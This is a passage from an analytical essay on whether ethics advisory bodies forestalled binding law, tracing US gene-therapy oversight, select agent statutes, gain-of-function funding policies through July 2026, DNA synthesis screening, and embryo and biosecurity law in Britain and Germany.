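In a later book, *The History and Future of Bioethics*, Evans proposed that bioethicists use social science to find out what citizens value, then work out which policies serve those values. A bioethicist who reviewed the book for *Commonweal* reported that Evans expected a profession that took religious concerns seriously to reject new technology much more often. If that is right, thin debate favours permissive policy. But the National Commission wanted a broader law than Congress would pass, which fits poorly with his argument.

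### From laboratory hazards to gene therapy

Gene therapy is a better test of Evans's argument than recombinant DNA, because this time ethicists sat on the RAC. By 1982 the committee was running out of work. That year a presidential commission on medical ethics published *Splicing Life*, a report on the genetic engineering of humans. Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021) trace the report's effects in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

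*Splicing Life* was reassuring about somatic gene therapy, which changes a patient's body cells but is not meant to affect eggs or sperm. The commission compared it to a bone-marrow transplant. It was less reassuring about germline changes, which pass to the patient's children. The commission also suggested that the RAC might review proposals to put recombinant DNA into patients.

Much of what Evans describes was happening at the time. Al Gore, then a congressman, held three days of hearings in November 1982. In June 1983 the activist Jeremy Rifkin published a letter against germline engineering signed by 51 religious leaders and theologians, and Senator Mark Hatfield put it in the Congressional Record two days later. The letter did not prompt the RAC's involvement, however, because the committee had already agreed in April to help the NIH respond to *Splicing Life*.

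In 1984 the NIH appointed a working group of four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers and two policy experts. The ethicists included LeRoy Walters and James Childress, co-author of the textbook that had popularised the four principles. The group drafted a list of "Points to Consider" for researchers who wanted to try gene therapy, and invited the public to comment. It received only 15 comments, most of them on minor technical issues. The debate, which had drawn in dozens of religious leaders two years earlier, had narrowed to how to fill in a protocol, much as Evans would predict.

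The group did address the larger question. Over lunch on 1 April 1985, Childress, the lawyer Alexander Capron and the biologist Susan Gottesman drafted a passage on germline changes. Its later version said that the RAC "will not at present entertain proposals for germ-line alterations", and the policy stayed in force, substantively unchanged, until 2019. Childress, an ethicist, had thus helped to write a refusal of the very application that the religious leaders had opposed, though Evans's supporters might say that the group postponed the difficult question to create what Walters and colleagues call a "safe haven" for somatic therapy.

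The refusal had limited force because the "Points to Consider" were only a funding condition. Several congressional leaders wanted a new regulatory agency for human genetics, and Walters and colleagues say that the RAC's offer to review protocols "forestalled the creation of a new regulatory agency". Walters was a member of the working group, so this admission is the clearest sign so far that professional bioethicists took part in substitution. However, support from several leaders is weaker evidence than a bill approved in committee, and the new agency would have overlapped with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already regulated experimental treatments.

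The FDA gradually took over the regulatory review of gene-therapy trials. From 1996 it did this alone, and researchers could send it their protocols in confidence. The RAC still discussed novel trials in public, but it no longer approved each one.

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers had recruited fairly healthy adults instead of dying newborns, partly because the bioethicist Arthur Caplan had advised them that the parents of a dying baby could not consent freely. The advice addressed a real problem with consent, but it also meant that the people put at risk had much more to lose. The FDA later faulted the researchers for failing to report earlier side effects properly. One of the researchers, James Wilson, had a financial stake in a company that could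 have profited from the work.

The RAC provided a public forum for discussing such failures until April 2019, when its oversight role ended and the NIH disbanded it. The public lost open discussion of individual trials, but in this case binding regulation outlasted the ethics body. Since 2016, Congress has also barred the FDA from considering applications to produce heritable genetic changes, which turned the RAC's refusal into something close to a general ban. Walters and colleagues want to restore public discussion by having a presidential bioethics commission openly examine proposals for heritable editing while a regulator assesses their safety.

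### Did bioethicists overlook danger to third parties?

When the RAC moved from reviewing laboratory work to reviewing research on patients, its main concern became danger to research participants rather than danger to everyone. Bioethicists arrived at the same time, but the safety record of recombinant DNA explains the change better than their influence does. A broader charge is that the whole profession focuses on individuals and their consent and neglects people who never agreed to take part. *Into the “New Normal”*, an article on public health after COVID-19, reports the related criticism that bioethics made individual autonomy sacred and treated social conditions as secondary.

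Publication counts allow a partial check. *Half a century of bioethics and philosophy of medicine* (Bystranowski, Dranseika and Żuradzki, 2022) analysed more than 19,000 texts published in seven leading journals since 1971. The researchers used software to group words that tend to occur together, interpreted 91 of these groups as topics, and estimated how much of each text dealt with each topic. Topics centred on patients and research participants had the largest share, about 20%. The topic they labelled "Committees" was among the most prominent, and nine of its ten most typical papers dealt with American rules on human subjects.

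| Subject | Share of journal content, 1976–1985 | Share, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation in research | 0.19% | 1.83% |
| International research | 0.18% | 1.34% |
| Public health emergencies | 0.04% | 0.96% |
| Hazards | 0.94% | 0.28% |

The figures support a moderate version of the charge. The journals published almost nothing on public health emergencies, the subject in the table that most obviously involves danger to third parties, while Congress was considering recombinant DNA and gene therapy. The subject's share was growing even before COVID-19. The decline of "Hazards" may have little to do with laboratories, because the software placed it closest to subjects such as euthanasia and the withdrawal of life support. The figures do not support the stronger claim that autonomy crowded out risk. Over the whole period, "Risk and precaution" had a slightly larger share than "Autonomy"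 (1.43% against 1.37%), although articles about risk often concerned research participants.

Bioethicists have also written whole books about danger to others. *Patient as Victim and Vector*, first published in 2009, grew out of a course taught during the SARS epidemic, according to Borovečki's (2022) review. *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013) collected 20 chapters on dual-use research. Michael Selgelid directed a bioethics centre, and David Resnik, a bioethicist at the NIH, wrote on whether scientists can regulate themselves. The philosopher Thomas Douglas applied expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability. But many of the other contributors came from peace studies, arms control and sociology. Both books appeared after Congress had passed its laws on dangerous organisms, so they are better evidence that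 the profession broadened than that it had always paid attention to such dangers.

### Who pays for bioethics

Some critics trace the profession's choice of questions to its funding. Tina Stevens, the historian who described the NIH's refusal to renew the Hastings Center's grant in 1975, emphasises the profession's dependence on the institutions it advises. Evans, in a summary of the research for *Playing God?*, similarly links the decline of religious argument to a shift in money and legitimacy from voluntary organisations to the state.

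The Human Genome Project is an example of the arrangement that worries them. Its first director, James Watson, set aside part of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications. He said people might have called him "a closet eugenicist" if he had delayed. Jasanoff and colleagues describe the programme as a defensive move by scientists who needed public money. That motive seems clear, but the programme did not keep Congress from legislating. In 2008 Congress outlawed genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers, a problem the programme's researchers had studied from the start.

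Carl Elliott, the philosopher who called the National Research Act a compromise, is more concerned about companies. His 2001 essay *Pharma Buys a Conscience* objected that drug and biotechnology firms were funding bioethics centres and paying bioethicists as advisers. A company can cite such advisers as proof of good conduct, and an adviser who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Defenders reply that companies make many of the decisions that most need ethical advice, and that bioethicists can disclose their fees. Disclosure lets readers discount a suspect opinion, but it doesn't replace independent criticism that a funded centre may have decided not to publish.

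Bystranowski and colleagues found that the share of bioethics journal content on the ethics of the drug industry more than tripled in 2001 to 2005, compared with the average for the previous decade. Typical articles dealt with drug prices, companies' gifts to doctors and companies' influence on medical education. This growth is evidence against the claim that corporate money silenced the profession, although the count doesn't distinguish criticism from defence or cover private advice. The timing also counts against corporate funding as an explanation for the missing law on recombinant DNA, because Elliott was writing about payments made two decades after those bills had failed.

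## Dangerous pathogens: criminal law for possession, advice and funding conditions for experiments

Between 1996 and 2002, Congress passed three laws that restrict who may ship, keep or use listed dangerous organisms, and a scientist who ignores them can go to prison. These laws do much less to regulate what a scientist with permission may then do to the organism. For that, the federal government has relied on advisory boards and grant conditions. Both sets of rules come from the same country and largely the same years, so comparing them helps to show when Congress was willing to legislate and, when it wasn't, whether expert advice hindered legislation.

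### Criminal law for possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail. A 1989 law had made it a crime to keep such organisms for use as a weapon. Simply owning them was legal, so prosecutors had to charge Harris with fraud for lying to the supplier.

In 1996 Congress used the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act to require the health department to list the most threatening biological agents and regulate their transfer. From 1997 a laboratory that shipped or received a listed agent had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But a laboratory that kept anthrax without shipping or receiving it did not have to register. When the anthrax letters arrived in autumn 2001, the government therefore had no complete list of the laboratories that might have been the source.

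The letters killed five people. On 26 October 2001, three weeks after the first death, President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or quantity that research or another peaceful purpose could not justify. The act also barred some people from possessing listed agents at all, including anyone convicted of a serious crime and most citizens of countries the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. In June 2002, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act closed the gap in the 1996 law by requiring laboratories to register possession and use as well as transfers.

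A laboratory that wants to work with the listed organisms and toxins, called "select agents", must register with the CDC or, for threats to crops and livestock, with the Department of Agriculture. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and other records. The laboratory must write plans for security, safety and emergencies, keep an inventory, accept inspections, obtain approval for each transfer, and report any theft, loss or release. Possessing an agent without registering can be punished by up to five years in prison, and a person in one of the barred groups faces up to ten. The 2002 Act also allowed civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution.

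The government has used these powers. In 2007 the CDC stopped select agent research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report an infected worker and other exposures. The university paid $1 million in 2008. By comparison, the NIH could only have withheld its own grants.

Fear of terrorism produced these laws, and ethics bodies had almost no part in them. The presidential bioethics commissions at the time were working on cloning, stem cells and human subjects. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that before 2001 most analyses of biology's weapons potential had proposed tighter physical control over pathogens and access to them, so Congress had a proposal ready when the anthrax letters arrived. No one suggested relying on guidelines instead, since someone willing to mail anthrax to journalists would not follow them.

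That view of the threat also limited what the laws could prevent. In 2010 the FBI closed its investigation, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters. Ivins already had authorised access to anthrax. A background check can exclude people with a disqualifying record, but it offers little protection against a trusted employee and none against accidents.

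The select agent rules require advance approval for a few narrow kinds of experiment, such as certain work that would make a listed organism resistant to drugs. The government can also list organisms created in laboratories, as it did with the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and certain coronavirus hybrids in 2021. Regulators therefore already had a statutory way to control dangerous experiments, but they used it only for one organism or one narrow category at a time.

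Scientists who prefer guidelines can point to the cost of these laws. Dias and colleagues (2010), writing in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found that the cost of each published paper on anthrax and Ebola rose two- to fivefold after the laws passed. Some of that rise may have come from Congress's heavy spending on biodefence at the same time, since new laboratories take years to publish. The laws did not drive scientists out of the field as a whole.

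### Self-governance for experiments

In October 2003 a committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, addressed experiments themselves. The geneticist Gerald Fink chaired the committee, and its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, came out as a book in 2004. Miller, in *Scientists Brave New Bioterrorism World*, described the committee's plan as a voluntary, self-policing system for reviewing American biotechnology experiments before they began.

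The committee named seven classes of experiment that deserved further review, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. It wanted local biosafety committees to review the experiments first and journal editors to check papers before publication. It took Asilomar as its precedent and presented the plan as a mixture of self-governance and an extension of the NIH's existing system.

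It also asked for a national board, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). NSABB (2013) later described the board's job as supplying "advice, guidance, and leadership" on dual-use research. In 2007 the board proposed a detailed system of local review. The government adopted no such system for almost five years, so the board's advice was slow to produce even a funding condition, let alone a law.

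Some supporters of self-governance openly hoped it would make legislation unnecessary. *Pathogen Security* presents codes of conduct and education as ways to strengthen biosecurity without more laws, and cites the recombinant DNA guidelines as a precedent. *Dual dual-use research of concern* reports that guidelines from professional bodies in the following years covered education and awareness but not legislation. This is good evidence of a wish to forestall a law, but not evidence that one was coming.

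### Codes of conduct

A code of conduct places fewer demands on scientists than a review system does, and after 2001 codes became a popular response to fears that research would be misused. Fazackerley's *Antiterror ethics code urged* reports that in November 2003 a committee of British MPs called for a code and warned scientists to regulate themselves more firmly. In November 2005 an international network of science academies issued a set of principles that academies in more than 60 countries endorsed. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* quotes the principle that scientists should refuse research with "only harmful consequences for humankind". Hardly any disputed experiment fits that description. Virologists who alter flu viruses expect their work to help with surveillance and vaccines, so they could sign the principle in good faith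 and continue their experiments.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, concluded in *The roles of codes of conduct in preventing the misuse of scientific research* (2005) that principles meant to cover all of science tend to be "bland and generic". It saw more value in detailed codes for particular fields and in the discussion that writing a code provokes.

Filippa Corneliussen (2006) went further in *EMBO Reports*, warning in *Adequate regulation, a stop-gap measure, or part of a package?* that debates about codes could be diverting attention from more serious questions. A code is a stop-gap only if somebody is working on the rule that will follow it, and it is part of a package only if the other measures exist.

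The best evidence for her concern comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons but has no inspectors. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections. Talks broke down at the end of that year, and *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts much of the blame on the American delegation. The Bush administration offered nine voluntary measures instead. Countries would carry out most of them through their own legislation. Its proposals included a code of ethical conduct for bioscientists.

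The treaty's members then put the "content, promulgation, and adoption of codes of conduct for scientists" on the agenda for their meetings in June and December 2005 (quoted in Dando and Rappert 2005, *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences*). According to the Arms Control Association's *Critical Guidance*, the June meeting led to no concrete action.

A binding inspection agreement was on offer, and what replaced it was much weaker. But the code can't have caused the agreement to fail, because the United States had rejected the agreement months earlier, out of concern for commercial and military secrets. At most, the code diverted governments afterwards by giving them something else to discuss, as Corneliussen suspected, which is less serious than stopping a treaty.

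In the Swiss discussions described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, most of the scientists doubted the value of national biosecurity regulation, and a majority also doubted the value of a code. Some found the existing codes too negative, others wanted more specific rules, and many asked how anyone would enforce them.

### The H5N1 dispute

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, submitted papers on versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passed from one person to another. The NIH had funded both projects, but no federal policy had required a dual-use review before they started, so the debate about the research began only after it was finished.

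In December 2011 NSABB recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work, but it had no power to compel them. The following month 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they later extended to about a year. In March 2012, after reading revised papers, the board supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to get that result. His complaint was plausible, because the NIH had funded the experiments and also ran the board's office, but the new information in the revised papers is enough to explain the vote.

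Only the Dutch government used legal compulsion in the affair. It used export-control law to make Fouchier apply for a licence before he sent his paper to the American journal *Science*, and then granted the licence.

American criminal law applied to Kawaoka's laboratory because H5N1 was a select agent. The FBI had to clear the staff, and the laboratory had to protect the virus against theft. Within those limits, the scientists and their funder could choose which experiments to do.

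While NSABB was meeting in March 2012, the White House published the first federal policy on dual-use research of concern. Agencies had to review the projects they funded on 15 agents for any of seven effects, such as wider host range or greater transmissibility, and reduce the risk where they found one. This was close to what the board had asked for in 2007, and the dispute seems to have prompted the government to act on it within a few months.

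### From a pause to a ban

Accidents at federal laboratories led to the next change. In the summer of 2014, CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily.

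The pause lasted three years. NSABB held hearings and advised on the design of a formal risk-benefit assessment, which the NIH commissioned from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. The NIH also paid the bioethicist Michael Selgelid for an ethical analysis. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. The health department's version applied to enhanced "potential pandemic pathogens", and by 2021 its committee had reviewed only three projects. Critics took this as proof that agencies were not referring projects they should have, though defenders could answer that few laboratories did such research.

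| Date | Measure | Main effect | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research of concern | Agencies review funded work on 15 agents for seven effects | Funding condition |
| September 2014 | Companion policy for institutions | Universities with federal money review such work locally | Funding condition |
| October 2014 | Pause on some gain-of-function work | No new grants for it on three kinds of virus | Withheld funding, voluntary pause |
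| 2017 | Review of enhanced pandemic pathogens | Department-level review before funding | Funding condition |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Wider list of agents, two levels of review | Funding condition |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspends suspect projects, orders a new policy | Presidential control of funding |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | No federal money for dangerous gain-of-function work | Funding ban |

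An experiment at Boston University in 2022 exposed the weakness of this approach. A team there made a hybrid of two variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, and the NIH asked why it had not heard about the work beforehand. The university answered that it had used its own money, so the federal review did not apply. But it did have permission from the city's public health commission. As in Cambridge in 1977, a local authority had power over research that the national funder could not control.

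By then, the argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory had made the subject partisan. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days and, in the meantime, to suspend federally funded work that might be dangerous. The order also called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, including proposed legislation wherever the government lacked authority.

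### What the July 2026 policy contains

The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The United States Government (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research in two parts, and a project must meet both. First, it must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

1. enhancing the agent's harmful consequences;
2. disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
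3. making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
4. increasing its stability, transmissibility or capacity to be spread;
5. altering the hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a host population more susceptible;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, it must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The policy forbids federal funding for anything that meets both conditions.

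The seven outcomes repeat almost word for word the seven effects that the 2012 policy took from NSABB's work. The 2012 policy used them to select projects for review. The new policy uses them to define what the government won't fund, and it drops the list of agents, so the definition can apply to any microorganism capable of causing harm. Advisers who favoured self-governance therefore supplied most of the wording for a prohibition, though it applies only to funding.

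If research only might produce one of the outcomes, the lead scientist must declare the possibility in writing, and a local panel of at least five life scientists helps prepare an analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, a new national body reviews it, normally within 90 days, and the agency makes the final decision.

The policy calls this an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. Ethics is one of 13 fields its members should cover. The local panels don't have to include an ethicist or an outsider, though the policy encourages universities to add community members. In that respect, the panels are less open to the public than the biosafety committees of the 1970s.

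If one researcher violates the policy, the whole university may lose its current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Unlike earlier policies, this one also requires recipients to agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. A university that knowingly makes a false declaration could therefore be sued as well as lose its grant. Recipients still take on these obligations only by accepting the money.

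An institution that takes federal life-science money must look for dangerous work in all its laboratories, including privately funded work, and report it every year. This requirement would have covered the Boston experiment if it met the definition. But the policy only "strongly" encourages institutions to prevent dangerous work that is privately funded, and does not forbid it. It likewise encourages companies with no federal money to prevent such work, and warns that failure may affect their eligibility for that money later.

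According to the first footnote, "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such research by US entities, and an interagency working group will explore what to do about private funding. The executive order had asked for a legislative proposal by November 2025, but eight months after that deadline the subject had gone back to a working group.

One passage of the new policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 120. CIDRAP expected implementation in mid-November, which matches the shorter deadline of 17 November. The national review body was due by 18 October, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their panels. By early December it was unclear from public reports whether the agencies had met either the October or the November deadline. The only part of the policy certain to be in effect was the hold on projects suspended in 2025, which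 NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) continues until both the guidance and the review body exist.

The select agent rules remain unchanged, and the preference for funding conditions continues. NIH (2026) proposes extending the old recombinant DNA guidelines to other biohazards while keeping them as a condition of its awards.

### The case against a broad ban

Scientists who oppose the ban argue that experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous can also reveal what to watch for in nature and which vaccines will fail. A microbiologist who studies drug resistance may first have to produce it in the laboratory. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should fund safer facilities and better training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research". On this view, a ban would also cause deaths by delaying treatments.

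The 2025 suspensions support the narrower complaint that the government chose badly which research to restrict. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, about half of the 40 paused projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Officials also stopped some antibody research that was not directly related to altering a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to frighten researchers away from infectious disease in general.

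Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for stricter control for more than a decade, also has doubts about the policy, which he thinks could turn out either too lax or too strict. The second half of the definition leaves room for both, because reviewers must predict whether an experiment "could" cause serious consequences for society and weigh possible medical benefits in doing so. A cautious official could ban far more under that wording than a permissive one.

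Experts have disagreed enormously about such forecasts. In the journal *mBio*, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) used infections reported by select agent laboratories to estimate a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that a worker would catch the organism under study. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that an infection with a highly transmissible flu virus would spread widely, and got a risk of starting a pandemic of between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each laboratory each year. Fouchier replied in 2015 that, with his own laboratory's precautions, a pandemic should start this way less than once in 33 billion years.

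The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Fouchier's assumes that several safeguards work independently of one another, but people who make one mistake often make another. The higher estimate applies the safety record of ordinary high-containment laboratories to a laboratory with extra precautions. Even a risk far below that estimate would justify strict control, because a pandemic can kill millions. But with this much uncertainty, both sides have a reasonable argument, and a precise criminal law is hard to write.

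### Gene synthesis: from custom to bill

A customer could in principle buy parts of a dangerous pathogen from a company that makes DNA to order, so many of these companies have screened orders voluntarily for years. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how screening moved from industry custom into executive policy and then into bills, with the industry's support.

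On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), check who the customer is and report suspicious requests. Under the previous framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own screening. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a federal standards agency will verify it. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

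A private laboratory can still buy DNA from a supplier that does no screening. NTI, a Washington security organisation, asked Congress to close that gap in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published a week after the policy. Both chambers have bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. Major suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole American market because firms that screen now compete against firms that save money by not screening.

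Voluntary rules have made a law easier to propose here, but Congress has not yet passed one. NTI hopes for one early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Hopkins lists gridlock among the obstacles.

### Did advice hold back a statute?

For most of the period, no federal bill on dangerous experiments was close enough to passing for advice to stop it. The nearest thing to a binding rule after the H5N1 dispute was a regulation that the health department proposed in 2015 but never adopted. It would have added H5N1 viruses of this lineage to the department's own select agent list and put those that scientists had made transmissible between mammals in the strictest category. The ongoing NSABB review may have made the rule seem less urgent, but so may the fact that H5N1 was already on the Department of Agriculture's list.

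Congress had a clearer opportunity in December 2022, when it included a section on risky pathogen research in a large spending act. The section restricted funding for some foreign research and told the White House to review its oversight policies at least every four years, but it left the main rules to executive policy. This is the best sign that the existing review system made a statute seem unnecessary, though it doesn't show that a majority would otherwise have voted for a general ban.

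Later bills mostly accepted the same limit. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, which he introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would create an independent board with power to block grants. A Senate committee approved it. The bill would govern only federally funded research, so even if it passed, it would leave private laboratories alone. Paul and his allies treated the thin record of the existing review committee as a reason to legislate, which suggests that advice can help the supporters of a law when it visibly fails.

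In 2023 one state, Florida, banned research likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, regardless of who funds it. The law took that term from the 2017 federal review policy. In Germany, the H5N1 dispute led the national ethics council to propose a statute. These examples make it hard to argue that expert review necessarily stops legislators from acting, or that such a rule is impossible to write into law.

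The charge of narrowing the debate is more plausible for the years before 2011. Fink's committee and NSABB consisted largely of scientists and treated dangerous experiments as a matter for scientists to review among themselves. Congress had just shown, by passing the select agent laws, that it would accept heavy regulation of laboratories. But no group comparable to Fink's committee or NSABB worked out what a licence for the most dangerous experiments might look like, so no draft was ready when the ferret papers arrived, whereas one had been ready for possession in 2001. Professional bioethicists share some responsibility for that omission, but they had little power over either body's agenda.

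Even with a draft, other obstacles would have remained. An inspector can open a freezer and see whether it holds a listed organism, but nobody knows an experiment's result until someone has done it. Scientific societies and the NIH were also better placed to resist a law on experiments than a law on theft and terrorism. Screening bills avoid the first difficulty, because an inspector can check whether a company screens its orders, and much of the industry supports them. If Congress still has not passed them in 2027, arguing that the November policy is enough, that will be stronger evidence of substitution than anything in the history of gain-of-function research.

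## Ethics bodies that asked for law: Britain, Germany, China and the cloning debate

Ethics bodies in three countries asked for binding law, which they would rarely do if they tended to displace it. A British committee chaired by a philosopher proposed criminal penalties for some embryo research in 1984, and an American commission asked Congress to ban the cloning of children in 1997. Germany's national ethics council called for a law on dual-use research in 2014. Only the British committee got most of what it wanted. China's criminal law on gene-edited babies arose instead from a scandal in which ethics review had failed.

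### A licence for embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. Four years later the government set up an inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock, and ministers used it as a reason to delay legislation. In June 1984 an MP asked for a law to license every establishment that did IVF or embryo research. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, the minister Kenneth Clarke replied that the government would decide after reading the inquiry's report. The report came out five weeks later and recommended much the same law.

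*A 14-day limit for bioethics* reports that the committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public. The committee never published this material or showed how it had affected the conclusions. The 16 members disagreed about the moral status of embryos. Three opposed all research on them, and four others opposed creating embryos for research. The majority proposed a statutory licensing authority and wanted to make it a crime to keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days.

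At about that age the primitive streak appears, a faint line that marks where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer become twins. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* recounts that the Ethics Advisory Board of the US health department had already proposed the same limit in 1979. Scientists could barely keep embryos alive at all then, so 14 days seemed ample and the limit hardly restricted researchers. But the department never adopted the board's report, and it let the board lapse in 1980. Congress has since barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, but no federal statute sets a time limit for a privately funded laboratory. The British and American bodies gave nearly identical advice five years apart, so the advice itself can't explain why only Britain turned it into law.

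Many British legislators wanted much stricter rules than licensing. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped embryo research. The next month the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists founded a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which AIM25, a catalogue of London archives, describes as an interim measure. The Council, which funded medical research, paid for the authority from its government grant, according to Hansard (1985). In June, Powell's opponents used procedural delays to make his bill run out of time.

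The authority may have helped to forestall the ban. The Spectator (1986) complained that the two medical bodies had rushed into a "legislative vacuum", and that embryo experiments were becoming an accepted part of national life. However, Powell's bill won its main vote by a large majority and failed because its opponents used up the available time, which they could have done without a voluntary authority.

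The authority did not prevent the licensing law that Warnock had proposed, though the law took six years. The government consulted the public again in 1986 and published its plans in 1987. Hansard (1990) records a minister confirming in January 1990 that there was still no legislation controlling the freezing of embryos. By then a bill was before Parliament with two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and the other licensing it, so Britain would have a law whichever clause MPs chose. In April 1990 they voted by 364 to 193 to allow research, without instructions from their parties.

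The UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* prohibits anyone from creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body without a licence, whoever pays for the work. A committee of the new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority decides on each licence and must normally have the premises inspected before it grants the first one and once a year afterwards. No licence can allow anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appears, which the Act treats as happening by day 14, not counting any time the embryo is frozen. Inspectors can check a laboratory's records against that limit. The maximum prison sentence is two years for unlicensed research and ten years for keeping an embryo past the limit.

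At least half of the Authority's members must come from outside embryo research and fertility medicine. American biologists had fought this kind of lay control in 1977, when they had guidelines as an alternative. British embryologists found licensing more acceptable because they were facing a possible ban.

The statute has lasted, and Cave (2023) notes in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)* that the Authority has survived several proposals to abolish or merge it. The Act originally allowed research for a few purposes, such as treating infertility and understanding miscarriage. Parliament added more purposes in 2001, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*. In September 2015 the London biologist Kathy Niakan applied for permission to edit the genes of human embryos with CRISPR, a technique that did not exist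 in 1990. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats genome-editing debate* explains that the Act already required her to have a licence and prohibited implanting the embryos.

### Genetic manipulation under a workplace law

Britain had made binding rules on recombinant DNA much faster, because it didn't need a new statute. In late 1976 the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, whose members included trade unionists and representatives of the public as well as scientists. The group advised laboratories on the precautions an experiment needed. From August 1978, regulations required anyone planning such work to notify both the group and the Health and Safety Executive, the government's workplace inspectorate. At about that time, the American bills on the same subject were failing in Congress.

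The regulations were made under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which Parliament had passed mainly with factories and building sites in mind. The Act requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else the work might endanger, as far as is reasonably practicable, and it places a similar duty on the self-employed. It lets ministers make detailed regulations for particular hazards. Inspectors can enter a workplace, order dangerous work to stop and prosecute.

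In terms of the forestalling model, the 1974 Act greatly reduced the effort needed to get a binding rule. Ministers didn't have to find time for a bill, create an inspectorate, set penalties or persuade Parliament that private laboratories should be covered, since the Act already dealt with all of this. They needed only to define genetic manipulation and say what laboratories had to report. Fredrickson's committee in Washington had looked for a similar shortcut in 1977 and found none. Because the law made compliance compulsory, the British advisory group could concentrate on technical advice and still have influence without being a regulator.

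A smallpox outbreak in 1978 showed the reach and limits of the general Act. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease and died. Research ethics rules tend to overlook bystanders like her. The Health and Safety Executive was able to prosecute the university under the Act, without a specific law on dangerous pathogens, but it lost. The Act also deals with safety, so it offered little to people worried about the deliberate misuse of results or the genetic engineering of humans.

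### Germany: the scientists' committees win

After the dispute over H5N1 bird flu in 2012, the German government asked its Ethics Council whether existing laws and codes were adequate. The German Ethics Council's *Biosecurity* (2014) answered that Germany had many rules against laboratory accidents but no coherent system for preventing misuse. The Council examined the codes of conduct that German research organisations had adopted and concluded that codes and training were not enough. It asked for a law with four main parts:

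1. a legal definition of dual-use research of concern, meaning work that others could directly misuse to do serious harm;
2. a duty on researchers, whether publicly or privately funded, to consult a national commission before starting such work;
3. a commission that included scientists, security experts and people from civil society;
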